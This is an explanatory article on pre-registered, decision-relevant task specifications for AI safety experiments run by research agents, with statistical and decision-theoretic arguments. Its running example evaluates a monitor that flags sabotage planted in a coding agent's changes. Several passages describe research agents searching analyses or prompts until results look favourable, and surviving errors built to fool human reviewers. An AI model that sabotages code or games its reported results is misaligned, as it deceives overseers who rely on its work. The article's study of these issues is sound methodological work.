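# Pre-registered hypotheses and decision-relevant predictions as task formats for AI safety experiments

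## What a pre-registered, decision-relevant task is

AI safety experiments test how AI systems behave and whether proposed safeguards work. For example, an experiment might measure how often a language model lies under pressure, or how much sabotage a monitoring system catches. Research agents, which are AI systems that plan, code, run and write up experiments with little human help, now do a growing share of this work at low cost. In April 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, said its automated alignment researchers cost about $22 an hour, including computing. That August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that model fees alone were roughly $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid human researchers.

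When an extra experiment costs so little, what people learn from it depends heavily on the assignment. Anthropic similarly concluded from its April work that the bottleneck was moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations. For a research agent, the assignment is a task specification, a written document that sets out what to test and how someone will judge the result.

Pre-registration, a practice borrowed from medicine and the social sciences, means recording the hypothesis, methods and analysis plan, with a timestamp, before seeing the data. In a pre-registered, decision-relevant task, researchers also record beforehand what someone will do differently depending on the result.

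### Three ways to set a task

In the simplest kind of task, the agent tries to raise a score. In Chen and colleagues' study, for example, each agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, saw the model's score on a set of safety benchmarks, and tried again. An agent given this kind of task has reason to try as many methods as it can and keep whichever scores highest. That works well when the score is close to what people want, but it reveals little about why a method works, and the highest score overstates how good the winning method is. Chen and colleagues note that their best result is biased upwards because it is the maximum of roughly 150 noisy evaluations.

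A second kind of brief poses an open question. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* contains many, such as when people can take a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) at face value. The question doesn't include a hypothesis, a comparison or an account of what a developer would do with the answer. An agent given it has to choose what to measure, on which model and against what, and it can keep making these choices after the first results arrive. People working this way discover things nobody had thought to ask about, but they also report stray patterns as findings.

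The remaining option is to state a claim that could be false and specify how to check it. The agent then carries out the plan and reports what happened. The drawback is that the creative work has to be done when writing the specification, and if the hypothesis is badly chosen, the experiment will give a clear answer that nobody needed.

In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as correct, from fuzzy ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. They point out that even seemingly crisp tasks involve many judgement calls. In automated red-teaming, where one AI system searches for bad behaviour in another, the agent decides which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to interpret a transcript and how to present the results. They also expect the surviving errors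 to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch, since training rewards work that looks right to human judges. A specification that settles such choices early at least lets a reviewer assess them before a striking result can bias the review.

### What the specification contains

Suppose a company uses an AI coding agent and a second model, the monitor, that reads the agent's changes and flags possible sabotage. The monitor currently sees only the agent's actions. Showing it the agent's written reasoning too would double the running cost, so the company wants a research agent to find out whether doing so is worth the extra money.

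| Field | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The claim under test, in a form that can fail | Seeing the reasoning raises the share of sabotage caught by at least 10 percentage points |
| Rival hypothesis | Another explanation that predicts something different | Any extra text helps, so reasoning borrowed from an unrelated task works just as well |
| Baseline | The comparison condition, or the result to expect if the hypothesis is false | The monitor with actions alone, plus a second comparison with borrowed reasoning |
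| Measure | What to count, and how | Share of planted sabotage flagged, at a threshold that flags 1% of honest changes |
| Sample size and stopping rule | How much data to collect, and when to stop | 600 sabotaged and 3,000 honest changes, each run once per condition, with no look at the results before the end |
| Analysis plan | The calculation and the treatment of awkward cases | Difference in catch rates with a 95% interval; a refusal by the monitor counts as a miss |
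| Predicted result | What the author expects, with a probability | 60% that the gain reaches 10 points over both comparisons |
| Decision rule | Which action follows from which range of results | Pay for the reasoning if the estimated gain over both comparisons is at least 10 points; otherwise keep the cheaper monitor |
| Free exploration | What the agent may look into without a plan | Which kinds of sabotage slip through, under a separate heading |

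The 10 points are the smallest effect of interest, meaning the smallest that would change the decision. This figure depends on what the company would pay and what a missed sabotage would cost it, so a statistician cannot supply it. It also determines how much data the experiment needs. With 600 sabotaged changes per condition, the estimated gain has a margin of error of up to about six points either way, which is enough to distinguish a gain of 10 points from no gain but not from a gain of 8.

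A careful author would also include a positive control, a condition with a known effect that shows the experiment could have detected one. Here, the control could be fifty crude sabotages that any working monitor would flag. If the monitor misses those as well, the likely cause is a bug in the agent's code, and the absence of a gain is not evidence for or against the hypothesis.

The stopping rule removes the temptation to add data until the result comes out right, but it need not rule out all additions. *Gubernaut* (2026), a paper on a controller that regulates simulated emotion in language-model agents, describes a study that registered its additions in stages. The researchers locked the plan for their main result, with fixed pass and fail criteria, on 10 June 2026, before generating any of the data, and unblinded the results the next day. On 20 June they registered an extension to a fourth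 model family. The extension could add rows and columns to the results table but could not change existing ones, so a reader who suspects the researchers of adding models until the count passed can check the earlier table, which has its own timestamp. The dates also suggest that locking a plan need not delay such work much.

The analysis plan limits what methodologists call degrees of freedom, the defensible choices in an experiment or analysis that someone can vary until a wanted result appears. The best-known abuse is p-hacking, which means trying analyses until one is statistically significant and reporting that one. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, lists the choices specific to language models, such as the model version, the wording of the prompt, the randomness setting, the retry policy and the handling of refusals. Cost is central to the paper's argument.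 Experiments on people also leave much room for choice, but recruiting and paying participants makes it expensive to try every variant. Standard machine-learning benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their fixed test sets and metrics leave less to vary. Experiments on AI agents leave many choices open, and each extra trial takes seconds and costs cents.

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, Chan proposes that people test their understanding of AI systems by predicting the results of evaluations before running them. A prediction in a task specification can also warn the author early that an experiment may not be worth running. An author who puts 98% on one outcome should have a good reason to run the experiment anyway.

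Statisticians use "decision rule" in a narrower sense than a decision-relevant task requires. In Vaccaro's template, it means the threshold for interpreting a result, such as a significance level or a minimum effect size. For a decision-relevant task, the rule must also specify the action to take. Anyone can then at least roughly estimate the value of information, which is the expected gain from choosing after seeing a result instead of before. That value is zero if every plausible result leads to the same action.

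A deviation is any departure from the registered plan. For example, the provider might withdraw the monitor model halfway through the experiment, leading the research agent to switch to its successor. If the agent records the switch and the reason for it at the time, the deviation becomes an amendment, and readers can judge how much it matters.

### Confirmatory tests and confirmation-seeking ones

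In statistics, a confirmatory analysis tests a hypothesis that was fixed before anyone saw the data. An exploratory analysis looks for patterns and produces hypotheses for later tests. The word "confirmatory" misleads outsiders, because a confirmatory analysis can refute the hypothesis, and a good one probably will if the hypothesis is false.

A confirmation-seeking experiment, by contrast, is one that someone has chosen or analysed so that it is likely to support the favoured hypothesis whether or not that hypothesis is true. Pre-registration is meant to produce more confirmatory analyses and fewer confirmation-seeking experiments, but an agent can still try fifteen prompts and register the one that gives the desired answer. For this reason, Vaccaro wants researchers to disclose their pilot runs. An agent can also register a test so easy that its hypothesis could hardly fail. A timestamp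 does not prevent this, so the rival hypothesis is the better protection.

The format is also meant to prevent uninformative experiments, where no possible result would change a belief or a decision enough to matter. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs*, a forum essay on which research to delegate, gives an example from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from its internal workings. Researchers could explain 40 to 60% of a behaviour and have interesting-looking results, but finding the part that mattered for safety plausibly required explaining 99% or more. The essay argues that nobody knew well enough what to measure, so a lot of output could pass for progress, though it does not call the work wrong.

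An experiment can have one of these faults without the other. Suppose the agent in the monitoring example tries twelve prompts for the monitor that sees the reasoning, tries one for the monitor that does not, and reports the best of the twelve. This is confirmation-seeking, but the company will still act on the answer, and a poor result after so much help would be a strong reason to drop the idea. Now suppose the comparison is fair and fully registered, but the company has already signed a contract that supplies the reasoning at no extra cost and will use it whatever the catch rate. The experiment is then useless for that decision. A search wide enough to guarantee a favourable result produces both faults, because a reader who knows about the search learns nothing from the result and a reader who does not know is misled.

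The two faults therefore need different remedies. A locked measure, stopping rule and analysis plan work against confirmation-seeking, but relevance depends on the decision rule and the smallest effect of interest. Neither set of fields can establish that the measure stands for what people care about. For example, planted sabotage may be quite unlike the sabotage a capable model would attempt. Bowkis and colleagues class this kind of inference, from a measurable proxy to real alignment, as a task on which human judgement is systematically flawed.

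### Who has proposed it for AI safety

Aaron Scher argued for a registry in a short forum note, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*. The note is undated, but Scher thanks colleagues for discussions during SERI MATS 4.0, a 2023 round of a training programme for alignment researchers, and the text was online by May 2024. Scher proposed a venue that accepts negative and neutral results, linked to a registry where researchers submit protocols ahead of time in return for guaranteed publication. The aim was to reduce publication bias, the habit of writing up only what worked. A fuller record would spare people from repeating failed ideas, and automated researchers might one day process thousands of small negative results, more than any human could read.

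Scher then raised several objections to the proposal. A failed project is weak evidence unless somebody competent ran it, so the registry would need reviewers, whose time might be better spent elsewhere. Some safety work is private. A public registry could draw attention to hazardous research, and even omissions might point a novice towards it. Writing up failures takes effort, and publishing in a little-known venue would bring too little benefit to justify it. Scher concluded that the full scheme "doesn't seem like a very good idea" and suggested more modest measures, such as small grants for writing up negative results and public support from senior researchers.

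Research agents can write up a failed experiment for a few dollars, which removes much of the cost of reporting it. The cost of reviewing doesn't fall as fast, and there is more work to review.

The nearest thing to Scher's venue is the Alignment Journal, which began inviting selected submissions in 2026. Its editors say that negative results are in scope and that they want more of them, but they mean results such as impossibility theorems and refutations of published work. They decline without review any evaluation of a model's capabilities or propensities that lacks a theoretical or conceptual advance. The journal would therefore decline many of the small null results that Scher wanted to collect. It has announced paid reviewers and abstracts written by reviewers, among other features, but not registered reports, which are papers whose plans reviewers assess and provisionally accept before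 the results exist. A column in the magazine of the AAAI, a scientific society for artificial intelligence, found almost no registered reports in AI. The format is spreading in other fields. According to Academic Jobs, *Nature* opened it to every discipline it publishes, including engineering, on 27 May 2026.

Others have since asked for pre-registration without guaranteed publication. *Reproducibility* (2025) recommends that AI venues make it mandatory, but concedes that venues and reviewers would have to agree and that researchers in other fields associate the practice with more stress and longer projects. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research into whether AI systems scheme against their developers, notes that some papers had pre-registered parts of their analysis. This was evidently rare, since *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), itself pre-registered, calls the practice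 "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation.

The proposals give much more detail about locking the analysis than about the decision. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a six-phase protocol for AI evaluations. Evaluators write down their goals and success criteria in the first phase and send the plan to a time-stamped repository in the third. They choose between further training, further evaluation and deployment only in the sixth, after they have the results.

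## Statistical theory of committing to an analysis in advance

The statistical case for pre-registration begins with the p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real effect. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. If they fixed the analysis before seeing the data, and the test's assumptions hold, only about 5% of experiments where there is no effect will give a false positive.

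The guaranteed 5% limit on false positives applies to the whole procedure, including what the researcher would have done with other data. Under a fixed plan, the researcher would run the same calculation on any data. A researcher who chooses the calculation after seeing the data might have chosen another if the numbers had come out differently by chance, and each alternative is another chance for a false positive. The true error rate is then higher than 5%, usually by an unknown amount.

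### How false positives accumulate

The arithmetic is easiest when someone runs several separate tests. If there is no effect anywhere, each test has a 95% chance of correctly finding nothing. For k independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

This comes to 23% for five tests and 64% for twenty. For the agent that tried twelve prompts for the monitor, it would be 46% if the tests were independent. The real figure would be somewhat lower, because all twelve prompts are tested on the same sabotaged changes and tend to succeed or fail together.

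When k is known, the Bonferroni correction solves the problem by dividing the threshold by k, so each of the twelve tests would need a p-value below about 0.004. But a reader usually doesn't know k. *Preregistration Does Not Improve the Transparent Evaluation of Severity* (Rubin, 2024) criticizes pre-registration but gives a clear example of how it can help. In its example, a researcher registers three tests and reports only the significant one. A reader who checks the plan can calculate that the chance of a false positive was 14%, not 5%.

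Most flexibility in analysis is less obvious than running three tests and hiding two. In *False-Positive Psychology*, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect to measure how four common research habits change the false-positive rate. The basic experiment had two conditions with 20 observations each, and they counted how often at least one of the permitted analyses was significant.

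| What the simulated researcher was free to do | False positives at the 5% threshold |
|---|---|
| Choose between two related outcome measures or their average | 9.5% |
| Add 10 observations per condition if the first 20 showed nothing | 7.7% |
| Control for gender, or let the effect differ by gender | 11.7% |
| Run three conditions and report any two or all three | 12.6% |
| All of the above | 60.7% |

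With a stricter threshold of 1%, the combined rate was still 21.5%. In a separate simulation, the researcher started with 10 observations per condition, tested again after every addition, and stopped at the first significant result or on reaching 50. This produced a false positive 22% of the time.

Simmons and colleagues also ran a real experiment to show how respectable a false result can look. Students who listened to the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" were, according to their birth dates, nearly a year and a half younger than students who heard a different song (p = 0.040). The short write-up left out a third song, ten other measures and the researchers' checks for significance after roughly every ten participants. It also reported only the analysis that controlled for the age of each student's father. Without that control, the p-value was 0.33.

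Their remedy was mainly disclosure. Authors would decide the stopping rule in advance and then report every measure, condition and exclusion. They rejected statistical correction as a general solution because nobody can say which of the many degrees of freedom contributed to a given finding, and choosing how to correct for them would add another. They acknowledged that disclosure would not stop deliberate deception or reveal experiments that nobody wrote up.

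### One honest analysis can have the same problem

A researcher who runs only one analysis may still have a false-positive rate well above 5% if the choice of analysis depends on the data. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) distinguishes this case from fishing, where someone runs many tests and reports the best. In the paper's notation, a pre-registered test is T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ stands for all the choices about exclusions, measures and comparisons. When those choices depend on the data, the test is T(y; φ(y)), even if the researcher computes it only once.

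Suppose an agent divides the sabotaged changes into two equal groups by programming language, sees that the monitor's gain looks larger in one group, and tests only that group. If neither group has a real effect, the false-positive rate is about 9.75%, the same as if the agent had tested both groups and reported the better result, because it used the data from both to choose which one to test.

One of Gelman and Loken's real examples is a study reporting that women were more likely to wear red or pink at peak fertility. The researchers insisted that they had set out to test a single hypothesis, and Gelman and Loken accept this. But a pattern in red alone or in pink alone would also have fitted the hypothesis. The study compared days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle, which it counted as fertile, with all other days, while a similar study in the same journal that year compared days 7 to 14 with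 days 17 to 25. Each choice was defensible, and a different dataset could have made another choice seem obvious.

An analysis can therefore have an inflated false-positive rate even if the researcher acted in good faith or a log shows that an agent ran only one analysis. Critics can only guess what human researchers would have done with different data, but experimenters can test a research agent directly. They can give fresh copies of the agent the same instructions and data with the condition labels shuffled, then count how often the copies report an effect.

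Gelman and Loken add that these hidden choices matter much less when effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise. This helps experiments on language models, where extra trials are easy to run. However, a larger sample only averages out random variation. If an agent picks a prompt that happens to favour its hypothesis, that advantage will remain even after ten thousand trials.

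### Severe tests and rival predictions

Controlling false positives is part of a broader idea that philosophers call severe testing, which holds that a result supports a claim only if the test would probably have given the opposite result had the claim been false. Karl Popper, who made attempted refutation central to his account of science, and the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo both use the term but define it differently.

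Popper measured the severity of a test by dividing the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true by its probability on background knowledge alone. If a hypothesis gives an outcome a 90% chance but people would have expected it with 80% probability anyway, the ratio is about 1.1. If they would have expected it with 10% probability, the ratio is 9. Popper also wanted crucial tests, in which the hypothesis and an accepted rival predict different results.

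Mayo holds that a claim passes a severe test if the procedure would very probably have given a less favourable result if the claim were false. Severity therefore depends on the procedure that produced the evidence, including any unreported searching. A properly run test at the 5% threshold gives a severity of at least 95% for the claim that there is some effect. In Rubin's example with three registered tests, severity falls to 86%.

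The baseline and the rival hypothesis in a task specification let a reader check how severe the test is before the experiment runs. In the monitoring example, if the only comparison were with a monitor that sees actions alone, seeing the reasoning might raise the catch rate by 12 points. The same gain would appear if the rival hypothesis, that any extra text helps, were true, so the experiment would not test whether the content of the reasoning matters. The second comparison, with borrowed reasoning, does test this, because the expected gain over borrowed reasoning is zero under the rival hypothesis. With 600 sabotaged changes per condition, chance would then produce an estimated gain of at least 10 points in fewer than one in 3,000 experiments.

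By the same calculation, an estimated gain of exactly 10 points in the example is strong evidence that the true gain exceeds 5, with a severity of about 96%, but weak evidence that it exceeds 10. The severity of that second claim is only 50%, because a true gain of just under 10 would produce an estimate that high almost half the time. The company can still sensibly pay for the reasoning at an estimate of 10, since a small shortfall costs it little. But it would need an estimate of nearly 15 to report with 95% severity that the gain is at least 10 points.

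Severity also explains why searching through data is sometimes harmless, since it depends on how easily the search could have succeeded by mistake. In Error Statistics' *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), Mayo gives the example of searching a whole DNA database for a match to a crime scene sample. Nobody named the suspect in advance, yet a match is strong evidence if false matches are rare enough. With a million profiles and a false-match rate of one in a billion, the chance of any false match is about 0.1%. At a rate of one in 100,000, the same search would turn up about ten innocent people.

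### Making a null result informative

A non-significant result does not by itself show that there is no effect, because the experiment may have been too small or broken. Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. The relevant size is the smallest effect of interest, which is 10 points in the monitoring example.

Suppose the monitor that sees only actions catches 50% of the sabotage, and the monitor that also sees the reasoning catches 52%. The table shows what the company learns at each sample size, with the two conditions treated as separate samples.

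| | 100 sabotaged changes per condition | 600 sabotaged changes per condition |
|---|---|---|
| Power to detect a rise from 50% to 60% | About 30% | About 94% |
| Estimated gain | 2 points | 2 points |
| 95% interval for the gain | −12 to 16 points | −4 to 8 points |
| 90% interval for the gain | −10 to 14 points | −3 to 7 points |
| p-value for the claim that the gain is below 10 points | 0.13 | 0.003 |

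Neither experiment shows a significant difference. The smaller one would have missed a 10-point gain about 70% of the time, so the company has learned little from it. The larger one's result means a gain of that size is very unlikely.

Aczel's dissertation describes the equivalence test as a way to establish that two groups are equivalent. It is usually carried out as two one-sided tests. One checks whether the difference is reliably below the upper limit, here 10 points, and the other checks whether it is reliably above the lower limit, here −10. If both are significant at the 5% level, which happens when the 90% interval fits between the limits, the researcher can conclude that any difference is too small to matter. The larger experiment passes the equivalence test, but the smaller one fails. The company needs only the upper test, because it would keep the cheaper monitor whether the reasoning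 did nothing or made things worse.

The plan needs to state the limits, because a researcher who chooses them after seeing the data can set them just outside the observed interval, which is p-hacking in favour of a null result.

No equivalence test can detect a broken experiment. If a bug removed the agent's reasoning before it reached the monitor, both conditions would be identical, and a large sample would give a precise estimate of no effect. The fifty crude sabotages suggested earlier as a positive control would not catch this bug, because a working monitor flags them from the actions alone. A better control would add changes that look harmless but come with reasoning in which the agent openly admits sabotage.

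### The objection from weak theory

The best-known theoretical critique of pre-registration began as a preprint titled "Preregistration is redundant, at best". In the published version, *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) argue that a statistical test is only as informative as the link between the statistical model and the theory behind it. Somebody can register a random guess that comes true, but that doesn't make it a good theory. They also doubt that writing a plan makes researchers think better, since it doesn't teach them how to improve a theory. In the preprint, they made the stronger claim that the problem of multiple tests disappears when theory determines which comparison to make.

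The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers answered the preprint sentence by sentence in Bayesian Spectacles' *A Breakdown of “Preregistration is Redundant, at Best”*. He agreed that pre-registration does not compensate for weak theory and called it "a crutch for a crutch", meaning a small aid to statistics, which itself aids science. But he challenged the critics to name one theory in psychology that leaves no room for alternative analyses. Even astrophysicists, whose theories are far stronger, often hide key parts of the data from themselves while they decide how to analyze it.

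Theories about language models leave researchers at least as much room to choose an analysis. Vaccaro examined whether models show anchoring, a tendency to drift towards a number mentioned earlier, under 2,430 combinations of choices such as the model family, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong anchoring in reverse. The hypothesis that models behave like people in this respect did not determine which combination to use.

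In *Unpacking the Disagreement*, Donkin and Szollosi replied that the researcher's preferences shape the question and the design long before anyone registers a plan, and that generalising from any result requires a theory of what the sample represents. Both points hold for AI safety, as the gap between planted and real sabotage shows. A reply from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet accepts that applied behavioural work is only as good as the theories it draws on.

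Maziarz, in *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, grants that pre-registration makes p-hacking harder but argues that it leaves the incentives of science unchanged. An agent whose training rewarded striking results would have the same reason to search for them before the pre-registration is timestamped as after.

These arguments show that registration cannot make a hypothesis worth testing, but it still serves its narrower purpose of letting a reader see whether the reported comparison was the planned one.

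### The disputed line between confirmatory and exploratory work

Defenders of pre-registration have often justified it as a way to separate confirmatory from exploratory analysis. Nosek and colleagues (2019), in *Preregistration is hard, and worthwhile*, say that it reduces unnoticed flexibility and so clarifies which research was planned. Rubin objects that neither statistics nor philosophy has an agreed definition of the distinction. Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, challenge two claims that often accompany the distinction: that researchers must never use data twice, and that exploratory work implies poor statistics. They want reformers to prove such claims mathematically and state the conditions under which they hold.

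The rule against using data twice is too broad. Researchers running a medical trial can analyse data from the first half of their patients, then analyse it again together with data from the second half. If they set a significance threshold of about 2.9% for each analysis, the overall false-positive rate stays at 5%. Devezer and colleagues also show that a result can be consistent but wrong. In one simulated dataset, an analysis that ignored measurement error gave a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 12 for an effect whose true size was 20. Researchers who committed to that analysis in advance and repeated it would keep making the same kind of error.

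Following the psychologist Daniël Lakens, Mayo instead bases the case for pre-registration on severity. On this view, the plan matters because it helps others judge how easily the procedure could have produced a misleading result, whether the analysis is labelled confirmatory or exploratory. The labels still have practical uses. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* advises researchers who compare statistical methods to distinguish confirmatory from exploratory work and to register protocols, especially those with confirmatory parts. In *Preregistration of exploratory research*, Dirnagl (2020) argues that slight modifications would make registration useful for exploratory work too.

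Rubin makes a more radical objection: on Popper's definition, severity depends on the public relation between evidence, hypothesis and background knowledge, so a researcher's hidden searching is irrelevant. When a paper bases a claim about one hypothesis on one test, testing other hypotheses doesn't change that test's 5% error rate. That is true of each test, but if an agent tests twenty false hypotheses and reports only the significant results, every finding the reader sees is false.

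The case for pre-registration is harder to make in Bayesian statistics, which updates the probability of a hypothesis as data arrive. On many Bayesian accounts, the evidence is the same whether a researcher planned to stop at 100 observations or stopped there because the result looked good. Mayo objects in a post on Error Statistics that stopping because the result looks good still raises the chance of a misleading conclusion. Wagenmakers, himself a Bayesian, concedes that an ideal reasoner with complete data would not need pre-registration. He defends it because real readers see data that somebody has already selected, and because people adjust their sense of what was plausible once they know the result. The selection problem applies equally to anyone reading a research agent's report.

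### What happens when the plan changes

Advocates often describe pre-registration as "a plan, not a prison", but Rubin argues that allowing researchers to deviate from the plan undermines it. Suppose a plan specifies Student's t-test, which assumes that the two groups have equal variance, but the data violate that assumption. Switching to Welch's test, which does not need it, is good practice. But the procedure now includes two possible tests, and other datasets might have prompted other changes. Nobody can count all the possible changes, so the error rate cannot be calculated, and Rubin concludes that severity is no easier to judge than without a plan.

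That conclusion is too strong, because an unknown increase may be small. Student's and Welch's tests nearly always agree when the groups are the same size, so being able to choose between them adds very few false positives, but switching to a different outcome measure after a p-value of 0.08 can add many. Lakens suggests that reviewers consider which other analyses were defensible and what results they would have given. Reviewers can use the original plan to decide where to look for these alternatives.

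Authors can also plan for foreseeable problems by specifying Welch's test from the start or by stating when they will switch tests. Rubin mentions a proposal to include code in the preregistration that analyses the data automatically. Research agents write such code anyway, and they can first run it on thousands of simulated datasets that contain no true effect. The share of significant results estimates the procedure's false-positive rate under the simulated conditions, including any planned switches.

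Some problems will still be unforeseeable, such as a provider withdrawing a model halfway through an experiment. Restarting a medical trial could take years, but an agent running an experiment on language models can often record an amendment, discard the partial results and collect new data under the revised plan. This restores the original guarantee as long as the partial results did not influence the revision.

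## Decision theory of which experiments are worth running

An experiment with a sound analysis may still not be worth running. Decision theory offers a way to estimate beforehand how much the result would help whoever has to act on it.

### The value of information

Suppose someone must choose an action a, and the benefit B(a, θ) depends on an unknown fact θ. If they choose now, the best they can do is take the action with the highest average benefit. If they could learn θ first, they could pick the best action for each possible value of θ. The difference is the expected value of perfect information:

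EVPI = E[maxₐ B(a, θ)] − maxₐ E[B(a, θ)]

Here E is an average over the possible values of θ, weighted by their probabilities, and maxₐ picks the best action. Experiments produce noisy data y instead of the truth, so the more practical quantity is the expected value of sample information:

EVSI = E_y[maxₐ E(B(a, θ) | y)] − maxₐ E[B(a, θ)]

The inner average uses the person's beliefs about θ after seeing y, and the outer average covers all the results the experiment might give. If the same action is best after every result, the two terms are equal and the value is zero.

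According to *Value of Information* by Jackson, Presanis and colleagues (2017), Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out these concepts in detail in 1961. In a 1966 paper on information value theory, Ronald Howard described perfect information as the services of a clairvoyant and asked what a decision maker should pay for them. No experiment can be worth more than perfect information, so planners can reject any study that would cost more than the EVPI before working out its design. For the remaining studies, Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, subtracts the study's cost from EVSI to get the expected net benefit of sampling. Jackson and colleagues note that planners typically choose the sample size that maximizes this net benefit.

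An older measure, which Lindley proposed in 1956, does not require specifying a decision. It scores an experiment by how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty about an unknown quantity, and is meant for cases where the aim is to gain knowledge about the world.

### A worked example

Suppose a company is considering a change to its training method that might make its model give fewer deceptive answers. Adopting the change gains the company 10 units of value if it works and loses 4 units either way, for a net of 6 if it works and −4 if it doesn't. The company thinks the chance that it works is 0.3. Adopting it now would bring 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1 on average, so without more evidence the company should keep its current method, which brings 0. Adoption is worthwhile only if the chance that the change works is above 0.4.

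With perfect information, the company would adopt the change only in the 30% of cases where it works, gaining 6 each time. That information is therefore worth 0.3 × 6 = 1.8.

Now suppose a research agent can run a test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate. Of 1,000 proposals like this one, 300 would work, and 240 of those would test positive. Of the 700 that would not work, 35 would also test positive. A positive result therefore raises the probability that the change works to 240/275, or 0.87, and a negative one lowers it to 0.08. A company that adopts after every positive result gains 240 × 6 and loses 35 × 4, for a net gain of 1,300, so the test is worth 1.3 per proposal.

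If a unit stands for $10,000, the test is worth $13,000. At the $22 an hour that Anthropic reported for its automated researchers, $13,000 would pay for nearly 600 hours of agent work. With costs this low, almost any experiment with a positive value passes the screen. The screen should exclude experiments with no value, because they still take up readers' time.

Suppose instead that the agent tries many analyses and reports one that worked, raising the false-positive rate to 54% (a figure from controlled tests of AI agents, discussed later). If power stays at 80%, the 1,000 proposals produce 378 false positives and 240 true ones. The probability after a positive result is then 0.39, just below the 0.4 needed, so the company should ignore the result and the test is worth nothing.

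Searching usually finds more real effects as well as more false ones. If it also raises power to 95%, a positive result brings the probability to 0.43 and the test is worth 0.2, so most of the value is still lost.

A well-run test can also be worthless. If the company already puts the chance of success at 0.95, it will adopt the change without a test. A negative result from the original test, with its 5% false-positive rate, would lower the probability only to 0.80, still twice the probability adoption requires. Even perfect information would be worth 0.2 units, because it would save the company 4 units in 5% of cases.

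| Test | Probability before | After a positive result | After a negative result | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% power, 5% false positives | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.08 | 1.3 |
| 80% power, 54% false positives | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 95% power, 54% false positives | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 80% power, 5% false positives | 0.95 | 0.997 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 80% power, 5% false positives | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0 |
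| 95% power, 54% false positives | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.30 | 0.1 |

The last two rows show that when the company starts at 0.80, the searching agent's test is worth slightly more than the careful agent's, because its negative results are stronger evidence. If an agent tries everything it can think of and still finds no benefit, the change probably does not work.

This advantage depends on the extra power. A theorem first proved by David Blackwell in 1951 implies that a test with 80% power and 54% false positives is no better than the careful test for any decision. Randomly relabelling 13% of the careful test's positive results as negative and 52% of its negative results as positive would produce that weaker test, and adding noise never helps. No relabelling of the careful test's results would produce the version with 95% power, so that version can be better for some decisions.

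All these values assume that the company knows the true error rates. If it believes the false-positive rate is 5% when it is 54%, it will adopt the change after every positive result. With 80% power, it will expect to gain 1.3 per proposal but will actually lose 0.07, which is worse than never testing. Pre-registration therefore protects the value of a test by limiting the search and by letting the reader estimate how much searching took place.

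The starting probability of 0.3 is a guess, but the conclusion does not need much precision. The careful test has some value for any starting probability between 0.04 and 0.76, and its value peaks at 1.8 when the probability is 0.4. A reviewer who estimated 0.2 or 0.5 would also run the test. Disagreement matters more near the ends of the range, where a proposer who wants a project approved might shift the estimate towards the middle.

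### A decision rule with three regions

Real experiments give graded results, such as an estimated fall in deceptive answers, and some of these results will not settle the decision. A decision rule can therefore have three regions: adopt the change, reject it, or collect more evidence. The third region contains the probabilities at which another test would be worth running.

Suppose a second test had the same error rates as the first, made its errors independently, and cost 0.5 units. It would be worth running if the probability after the first test lay between 0.14 and 0.66. Below 0.14 the company should reject the change, and above 0.66 it should adopt it. This calculation allows for only one more test. A company that planned several rounds might keep testing over a somewhat wider range.

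Before it sees any data, the company can work out how strong the evidence must be to reach these limits. Starting from a probability of 0.3, it should adopt the change if the result is at least 4.5 times as likely when the change works as when it does not, and reject the change if this ratio is 0.38 or less. A plain positive result from the careful test has a ratio of 16 and a plain negative one 0.21, so either would be enough to decide. A positive result from the searching agent has a ratio below 2, so it would lead to another test.

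The specification also has to say what happens after an "undecided" result, so that researchers cannot use extra data to get around the stopping rule. A workable rule would allow one more experiment of a stated size and then apply the 0.4 threshold to the combined evidence, whatever it shows.

The company has no special reason to use the usual 5% significance threshold. If the test's estimate is normally distributed, a 1% threshold would reduce the test's power from 80% to about 56% and its value from 1.3 to 1.0, because the company would miss many useful changes to avoid a few harmless failures. If failures did enough harm, the stricter threshold would be better.

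### Go/no-go rules and if-then commitments

Drug companies often write rules of this kind before a mid-stage trial that will help them decide whether to pay for a much larger one. A common version uses two effect sizes, a minimum that would make the drug worth having and a more ambitious target. The team goes ahead if the data suggest the effect probably exceeds the minimum, and stops if they make the target implausible. In between, it looks at other evidence, such as side effects and the strength of competing drugs. Such rules are practical partly because the company that runs the trial also controls the next step, and the trial measures something close to what the company wants to know.

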